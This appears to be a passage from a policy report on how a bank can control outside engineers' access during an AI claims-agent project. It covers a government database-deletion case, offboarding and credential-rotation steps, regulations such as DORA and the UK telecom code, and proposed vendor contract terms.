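| 4:58 pm | He deletes a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
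| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 pm | He has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 pm | He starts copying 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from his work laptop to a USB drive |

Other accounts of the timing differ. According to the Department's announcement of the verdict, the deletions lasted "several hours". Deletions took place during the dismissal meeting, according to Bloomberg's account of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, relayed in *Virginia Twins Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (Dissent, 2025).

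According to the indictment, Muneeb's connection stayed open for about an hour after his dismissal. Opexus could have prevented the deletions by cutting off both brothers before the meeting. It is unclear why the company disabled only Sohaib's access in time. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that American employers often deactivate accounts before telling employees they have lost their jobs, and calls the practice neither generous nor humane. Employers can at least limit the practice to staff with privileged access.

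Even that step would not have recovered everything the brothers had. They still had their work laptops three days later, when someone wiped them by reinstalling the operating systems, and Muneeb took a government identity card to Texas on 24 February. The indictment also alleges that he had copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and was still using them to enter strangers' accounts that December. According to The Washington Times, Sohaib alleged in an email to agencies that the databases shared one username and password. He had reason to embarrass his former employer, but if he was right, that password would still have worked after one person's account was closed.

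The agencies could do little in that hour, because the accounts belonged to the vendor's staff and the databases were on the vendor's servers. A customer in this position needs a backup that nobody at the vendor can delete.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but changed his mind partway through the hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). A jury convicted him on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court originally set his sentencing for 9 September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it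 is for.

### Hearing about departures on the same day

Banks face this risk from their own staff too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced* reports that Miklos Daniel Brody, a cloud engineer, was sentenced to 24 months in prison for damaging the cloud system of a bank that had employed him and stealing its code. That bank knew when Brody stopped working there, whereas the hypothetical bank depends on its vendor to say when one of the vendor's engineers has left.

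It could easily need the information before the project ends. Suppose a fifth of the vendor's engineers leave each year, at a steady rate and independently of each other. The chance that at least one of the bank's six leaves during the twelve weeks is then:

1 − 0.8^(6 × 12/52) ≈ 27 per cent

If the bank learns of an engineer's departure three weeks late, an account with standing access stays open all that time with no legitimate user. The vendor should therefore tell a named contact at the bank on the day an engineer resigns, changes project or goes on long leave. If the vendor is dismissing an engineer, it has to notify the bank before it tells her, and the bank should confirm that it has removed her access before the dismissal meeting starts. An integrator has to give the same notice for its own staff.

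The bank also needs a check in case the vendor forgets to report that an engineer has left the project. Once a week, the vendor's manager can confirm the list of people still on the project, and the bank can suspend any engineer's account that nobody has used for two weeks. A returning engineer would need a few minutes to get the account switched back on.

### Closing the bank's project

The bank's original list of accounts and keys will be out of date by week twelve, because engineers with the administrator role can create more. Before the engineers leave, bank staff should search the systems for every account, key, connector, scheduled program and remote-access tool, and ask a named employee to justify each one. This search could find software like Gallo's, which would not appear on a list of approved accounts.

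| What remains | Closing step | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' staff and code accounts | Disable them, end open sessions and cancel tokens | Every old sign-in and token fails |
| Administrator and release roles | Remove the vendor's engineers | An engineer's account cannot create a server or install a version |
| Accounts for the pipelines and the claims agent | Name a bank employee responsible for each and replace its credentials | The old credentials fail and the night's work still runs |
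| Connectors approved through an engineer's sign-in | Move them to their own service accounts | They work after her account closes |
| Passwords in the secrets store | Replace every one the engineers could read | Each old password fails |
| Key to the vendor's model | Issue a new key that only bank staff can read | The vendor's service refuses the old key |
| Remote access and other remote tools | Close the engineers' connections and uninstall unapproved tools | A connection from outside the bank fails |
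| Error reports to the vendor | Stop them, or remove customer details | A day's outgoing reports contain no customer data |
| Test copy of past claims | Delete it, with its backups, or move it to a store only bank staff can open | A search finds no stray copy |
| Laptops, passes and sign-in devices | Collect them and check the serial numbers | The count matches the list of items issued |

In an on-premises installation, the developer will also want the bank to delete any spare copies of the model weights, such as one an engineer made while testing a server.

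Replacing a shared password is the step most likely to break something, because several programs may use it and nobody may have a complete list of them. Staff can do it in stages:

1. Create a second password for the same system and leave the old one working.
2. Move each known program to the new password.
3. Disable the old password for a full day and night, without deleting it, and see which programs fail.
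4. Fix those programs, delete the old password and try to use it once more.

Some systems allow only one password at a time, so staff must change it during a planned outage. If an engineer leaves on bad terms, the bank should start with step 3 and accept that some programs will stop. A one-day test can also miss monthly jobs, so it is worth checking the log for refused sign-ins over the following month.

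The final tests should use the engineers' actual credentials, because an administrator's screen may show an account as disabled while a token issued last week still works. A bank employee can keep a copy of each old key in a sealed store, try it from a machine outside the bank and confirm that the refusal appears in the log. These attempts would take perhaps an afternoon, and only they can reveal a mistake in the other steps. Once all the attempts have failed, the employee should destroy the copies.

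No test can show that an engineer kept no data. The bank can ask the vendor to delete error reports and claim records and to confirm the deletion in writing, but it then relies on the vendor's honesty and on how well the vendor knows its own systems. Keeping claim records off the engineers' laptops throughout the project gives better protection. A virtual desktop does this by running the work on the bank's machines and sending only a picture of the screen to the laptop.

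### Learning to run the system without the vendor

The bank will find it hard to close the engineers' accounts if nobody else can repair the claims agent. Maroochy's council had this problem. When the pumps failed, it turned to the contractor that had installed the system, and witnesses at Boden's trial thought the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's technical staff did. If the bank's staff know as little about the agent, the first wrong refund in week thirteen will be a good reason to reopen the engineers' accounts, and the project manager may decide to leave them open after a second one.

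Two bank employees should therefore work on the agent from the first week. At 40 hours a week each, they would spend 960 hours on it by the end of the project, a third of the vendor's working time. That is expensive, but employees who join in the last week will receive documents they can't yet judge. Employees who start early can ask an engineer why she set a filter at a particular level, or which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong, while she still remembers.

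Their notes should record those reasons, what each connector depends on, and how to restart the parts in the right order. The notes, code and test cases must be on the bank's own systems, because a handover document in the vendor's online workspace may disappear when the contract ends.

From week ten, the two employees should do the work while the engineers watch. They can use a list of ordinary jobs:

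- installing a new version and switching back to the old one
- replacing a connector's password
- tracing a wrong refund through the logs
- adding a new type of claim
- moving urgent cases to human handlers when the agent stops

Throughout week twelve, the engineers stay out of the systems and answer questions only when the employees get stuck. Each question shows what is missing from the notes. If the employees still cannot trace a wrong refund by Friday, the bank can pay for another two weeks of teaching, with a new end date for every account. This costs more than leaving the accounts open, and the vendor may have promised the engineers to another customer, so the bank should raise a possible extension with the vendor by about week eight.

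A small bank may not have two suitable people. It can hire another firm to run the agent or pay the vendor for continuing support, with bank staff approving each session. Either way, outsiders still have access, so the bank still needs to be told when one of them leaves and should repeat the closing tests whenever the outside engineers change.

A larger bank needs the second employee because the first may also leave. If nobody else knows how to work with the agent or has an administrator password, the bank depends on the first employee as it once depended on the six engineers.

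## Contract terms and regulations

Several steps in closing the bank's project depend on the vendor. It has to report a resignation the same day, delete claim records from its own systems and perhaps lend its engineers for two more weeks. A contract can require these steps, which the bank's firewalls and gateways cannot enforce. It can assign the vendor duties that apply outside the bank's network, give the bank a right to inspect the vendor's records, set deadlines for reporting problems and settle in advance who pays for a loss.

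A bank's contract can require the vendor to report the theft of an engineer's laptop within 24 hours, so that the bank can disable the engineer's accounts by the next day. The bank needs this report because its own systems record nothing unless the thief uses the laptop.

The term works only if the bank can tell when the vendor has breached it and can enforce it. A vendor that reports the theft ten days late may be vague about when it first knew. Outsiders know that Fireworks took three days to warn Uber only because Fireworks disclosed when it found the misuse.

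Regulation has the same weakness. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) argue that infrastructure rules assume risky activity is visible and traceable to someone responsible. They interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Managers at all but one said unapproved use of AI tools was common, and some of the users were administrators with elevated permissions. The study covered the organisations' own staff, but a vendor's engineer who pastes customer records into an unapproved tool would be at least as hard to spot.

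Enforcement is also slow. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the two sides try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can go to arbitration. The Services Agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 sets this period at 60 days. A right that the bank can use immediately, such as removing an engineer from the project, therefore protects it sooner than a right to compensation.

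### Rules for telecoms, banks and the power grid

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), revised in July, has the most detailed rules on outside engineers. The rules cover "third-party administrators", outside firms with administrative access to a telecoms network. One such firm may work on several networks, so an attacker who breaks into it could disrupt them all. The code cites APT10, a Chinese espionage group that broke into IT service firms and took data from their customers through trusted connections.

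The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes the code as non-binding guidance. Operators may meet their statutory duties in other ways, but the regulator, Ofcom, can require them to explain why, and courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Article 30 lists what their contracts for IT services must contain. The list is longer for services that support "critical or important functions", so a bank has to decide whether handling disputed payments is one. If it is, the contract must include inspection rights and a transition period when the contract ends.

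NERC's standard CIP-013 governs how North American utilities buy products and services for the more important grid systems, while CIP-005 covers vendors' sessions once they connect. Version CIP-013-2, which took effect in October 2022, requires a written procurement plan, but NERC does not enforce the contract terms or the vendor's performance. A utility may still comply if a vendor refuses its request for prompt incident notice.

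| | UK telecom code, version 1.1 | DORA, Articles 28 and 30 | NERC CIP-013-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Telecoms operators with relevant turnover of at least £50 million | EU financial firms | Utilities with covered grid systems |
| Approval of people | Operator lists the administrators and can have any of them removed | No list or veto | Plan covers vendor notice when a representative should lose access |
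| Logging | Operator records all administrators' access and obtains the vendor's related logs | Right to monitor performance, but no session logs specified | No session logs specified |
| Inspection | Vendor supports audits and tests | Full access and audit rights for critical functions | No right specified |
| Incident notice | Within 48 hours, with the cause within 30 days | Help during incidents, but no deadline in hours | Plan covers vendor notice, but sets no deadline |
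| Subcontractors | Operator must reduce risks from suppliers' own suppliers | Contract states whether the vendor may subcontract critical work, and on what conditions | No separate term |
| Exit | Penalty-free break clause for unresolved security failings, and a plan to move the work | Tested exit plan and transition period for critical functions | Plan assesses the risks of changing vendors |
| Does it reach an AI vendor's engineers? | Yes, if they administer the network | Probably, if they support a continuing service | Only through purchases for covered grid systems |

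All three place the main duties on the customer, who has to pass them on to the vendor by contract. DORA also gives European supervisors direct powers over technology providers that they designate as critical, while other vendors answer mainly to their customers. Supervisors can enter a critical provider's premises and seal its records. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the provider's service.

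It is less certain that DORA applies to a short engineering project. DORA covers digital and data services provided "on an ongoing basis", according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*. A vendor that hosts the bank's model and sends engineers to connect it clearly meets this definition. An integrator that supplies six people for twelve weeks could argue that it provides labour rather than a continuing service. The bank can avoid the argument by writing the same terms into both contracts.

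DORA also has few requirements about individuals. A bank could satisfy Article 30 without knowing the name of anyone who reads its customers' records. The telecom code is a better model on this point because it requires operators to list each administrator's role, responsibilities and expected frequency of access. The Pentagon's 2025 staffing rules go further by restricting engineers' countries of origin.

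The industrial standard IEC 62443-2-4 sets out the security capabilities that integrators and maintenance firms should have when they work on industrial control systems. These include running background checks where the law allows and telling the plant's owner when the people with access change. The standard would cover an AI vendor's engineers who connect an agent to a plant's controls, but it normally binds the vendor only if a contract or regulator requires it. The buyer should ask for evidence that the vendor has these capabilities and uses them, because a firm can have a good procedure for reporting staff departures and forget to use it.

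### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the index of its public terms, lists no customer contract for forward-deployed engineering. Anthropic's commercial terms do not mention engineers at a customer's site. Both companies presumably negotiate this work privately, and their deployment ventures may use their own contracts. The public terms are still a likely starting point for those negotiations.

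OpenAI has published strict rules for the subcontractors that deliver services on its behalf. Under OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), a subcontractor must:

- name everyone on the project at least 15 days before it starts, and report staffing changes within 24 hours
- verify identities and check criminal records for the past seven years, or for as long as the law permits
- give notice within two hours when someone with access to a customer's systems leaves or changes role
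- trace privileged actions to a named person or approved service account, and keep security logs for at least a year
- get the customer's written approval before moving its data out of systems the customer manages

These terms would be good for the bank, but they are promises to OpenAI, so the bank cannot enforce them unless its own contract repeats them. They also do not apply to OpenAI's own engineers. Neither the Services Agreement nor OpenAI's data addendum describes how the company vets its staff, although the agreement commits OpenAI to separate security measures. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no promise on vetting, but they limit access to confidential information to people who need it and are bound to protect it, and they make Anthropic responsible for what those people do.

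Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on customers' data, and OpenAI's bar it from using the data to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees. These restrictions cover what a customer submits to the service and the answers it receives, but not a claims database that an engineer reads on the bank's own server. The confidentiality terms should still apply there, but whether they cover general lessons that the engineer takes back to the product team could be disputed.

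A customer that runs Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud gets some further protection, because Anthropic has no technical access to the customer's instance, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. However, if Anthropic designates a model as a "Covered Model", it may retain the model's prompts and answers for safety reviews, even if it had agreed to keep nothing. The bank should check the designation before choosing a model, because the bank's prompts contain customers' letters and payment details.

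In the data addendum in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to report personal data breaches "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. Customers have 30 days to object to a new subprocessor, a firm that handles personal data for OpenAI. If the two sides cannot resolve the objection, either may end the affected services. OpenAI accepts liability for its subprocessors within the limits of the main agreement.

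Anthropic and OpenAI each set a low limit on their liability, generally what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* indicates that OpenAI kept this cap in its January 2026 agreement. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but not for an ordinary security failure. Anthropic's cap for beta services is $1,000, or the year's fees if they are lower.

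### Ten terms for the bank

The bank could put the following terms to its vendor. A lawyer would need to adapt them, and the figures are proposals.

| Subject | Term | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten working days before the project starts, the vendor names everyone who will have access, with their employer, location and completed checks. The bank may refuse or remove anyone. | NHS England's impact assessment misdescribed who could see patients' records |
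| Departures | The vendor reports a resignation or transfer the same day, and a dismissal before it tells the engineer. | Opexus left a dismissed engineer connected for about an hour |
| Data | Customer data stays on the bank's systems unless the bank agrees otherwise in writing. The vendor may not use it for anyone else. | Notion lost chat transcripts that it had stored with Fireworks |
| Incidents | The vendor warns the bank within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has stolen credentials or data that could affect it. It explains the cause within 30 days. | Uber waited three days for a warning |
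| Evidence | The vendor keeps its project logs for 13 months, stops deleting records after an incident and lets the bank's auditor inspect them. | Vodafone lost sign-in logs and visitor books after discovering the wiretaps |
| Subcontractors | No other firm gets access without the bank's written consent. Each one accepts these terms and may warn the bank directly. | An attacker reached Fireworks through its cloud provider |
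| New versions | The vendor describes each change to the model, filters and instructions, including new refusals. It supports the previous version for 90 days. | Claude refused some of a US health agency's prompts |
| Losses | If the vendor's staff or credentials cause a breach, it pays for the investigation, new credentials and customer notices, up to $10 million. | A cap based on fees may cover only a fraction of the loss |
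| Sharing | The bank may give technical details of an incident to regulators, police and other customers. | Secrecy can leave other customers exposed to the same attack |
| Exit | The bank may leave without penalty if the vendor does not fix a serious security fault within 30 days. The vendor supports the agent for three more months if asked. | Maroochy's council depended on its contractor to repair the pumps |

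Some of these figures have precedents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommends explaining an incident's cause within 30 days and keeping the most important logs for 13 months, so that they include changes made once a year. OpenAI gives its subcontractors 24 hours to report an incident. The incident term covers suspected incidents because a vendor that has to report only confirmed thefts could spend a week confirming one before reporting it.

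The bank can check whether the vendor is following the contract term on staff departures by comparing the vendor's staff list with the bank's own sign-in records. It can't check data the vendor holds elsewhere in this way, so it needs the right to inspect. Independent audit reports help, and OpenAI provides them once a year on request. However, the Pentagon depended on an assessor that Microsoft had chosen. To avoid the same dependence, the bank should appoint its own auditor for at least the systems its project uses.

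A fixed fee reduction for each day of late notice would make the incident term easier to enforce, because the bank would not have to prove what the delay cost. The reduction should be modest, or the vendor will have a reason to conceal when it first suspected the theft.

### Terms the developer needs

If the bank installs the model on its own hardware, the developer also needs promises from the bank. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) already cover software installed on customers' systems. Customers may use it only there, may not modify or redistribute it, and must delete every copy when the contract ends. They do not give OpenAI a right to inspect the machine, and they do not require the customer to report tampering. A developer could add three terms:

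- **Copies.** The bank keeps the weights only on listed servers and makes no backup or test copy without permission. This addresses leaks like the one at Mistral.
- **Inspection.** Twice a year, and after any alarm, an agreed inspector may examine the server, its cabinet, the list of administrators and the limit on outgoing data. This would reveal a server room that is less secure than the developer's own data centre.
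- **Tampering.** The bank reports an unexpected opening of the cabinet, an unknown device or an unplanned hardware change within four hours. It keeps the model switched off until the developer has checked the machine. This addresses physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

The inspector is another outsider near the bank's most sensitive data, so the bank should name, escort and record the inspector as it does the vendor's engineers. An independent inspector may suit both sides better than one of the developer's employees.

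A cap on liability can also hurt the developer. OpenAI's cap applies to both parties, and its terms for installed software incorporate the same limits. If a bank administrator copied the model's weights, the bank might owe no more than a year's fees unless an exception applied, such as gross negligence. That could be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Even without a cap, a small bank could not pay for the full loss, so the developer's main protection is its choice of customers and hardware.

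### Objections to relying on contracts

Good terms cost money to negotiate and check. A community bank may have no lawyer who knows this field, and a $50,000 inspection would be hard to justify for a $300,000 project. Operators with turnover below £50 million are not expected to follow the telecom code, although they still have legal duties. DORA allows the smallest firms to agree with a vendor that an independent third party will carry out inspections for them. Banks with the same vendor could also share an auditor. If ten of them split the $50,000, each would pay $5,000.

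Small customers also have little bargaining power. Anthropic can change its standard terms 30 days after posting an update, and a bank that objects may have no practical choice but to leave. Large buyers can negotiate better terms. In its agreement with California State University, OpenAI (2026) accepted that any work it does before both sides have signed is at its own risk, a term missing from its May 2025 standard form. This concession is small but useful for a bank whose project manager wants engineers to start early.

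Regulation helps most here, because a vendor that wants European banks as customers has to accept the terms they need to comply with Article 30. Elsewhere, a small bank can ask OpenAI for the promises that OpenAI demands from its own subcontractors, and OpenAI would struggle to call those terms impractical. If the bank can win only two changes, it should probably choose the staff list and the 24-hour warning. Both are easy for an honest vendor to provide and let the bank act before a loss grows.

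Caps on liability are harder to change. Suppose a contract caps the vendor's liability at the amount the bank has already paid, and the bank pays $400,000 at the end of each month. In week six, a thief uses an engineer's password to copy 200,000 customers' records. At an assumed $30 per customer for letters, new cards and support, the bank loses $6 million. It has paid one invoice, so the vendor owes at most $400,000, about 7 per cent of the loss. This kind of cap is lowest at the start of a project, when engineers are preparing data and need the widest access.

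Vendors have a reasonable argument for some cap. One intrusion can affect many customers, and a vendor that promised each of them unlimited compensation might go bankrupt and pay very little. The $10 million in the bank's draft is a compromise. It does not depend on fees, and the vendor can buy insurance to cover it. The bank should ask to see the insurance policy and check whether the policy's limit applies to each customer or to all of them together.

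Confidentiality terms can delay or prevent warnings about security problems. OpenAI forbids its subcontractors to tell a customer about an incident unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. If an integrator working for OpenAI lost a bank's password, the integrator would have 24 hours to tell OpenAI, and the bank would then wait for OpenAI to notify it. Under OpenAI's data addendum, the results of a customer's own audit are also OpenAI's confidential information, so a bank that found a weakness might need permission to tell another bank.

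Some control over these notices is reasonable, because early publicity can alert a thief and two firms may issue contradictory accounts of the same incident. But these reasons do not justify delaying notice to the affected customer, who can disable a password without publishing anything.

Under the telecom code, contracts should let operators share details of security issues where this reduces risk. DORA lets financial firms exchange threat information within trusted groups, but it does not expressly override a secrecy clause in a vendor's contract. The bank's sharing term can therefore be narrow. It could cover the attacker's network addresses, the fingerprints of malicious files and the type of credential stolen, but leave out the vendor's designs and the names of other customers.
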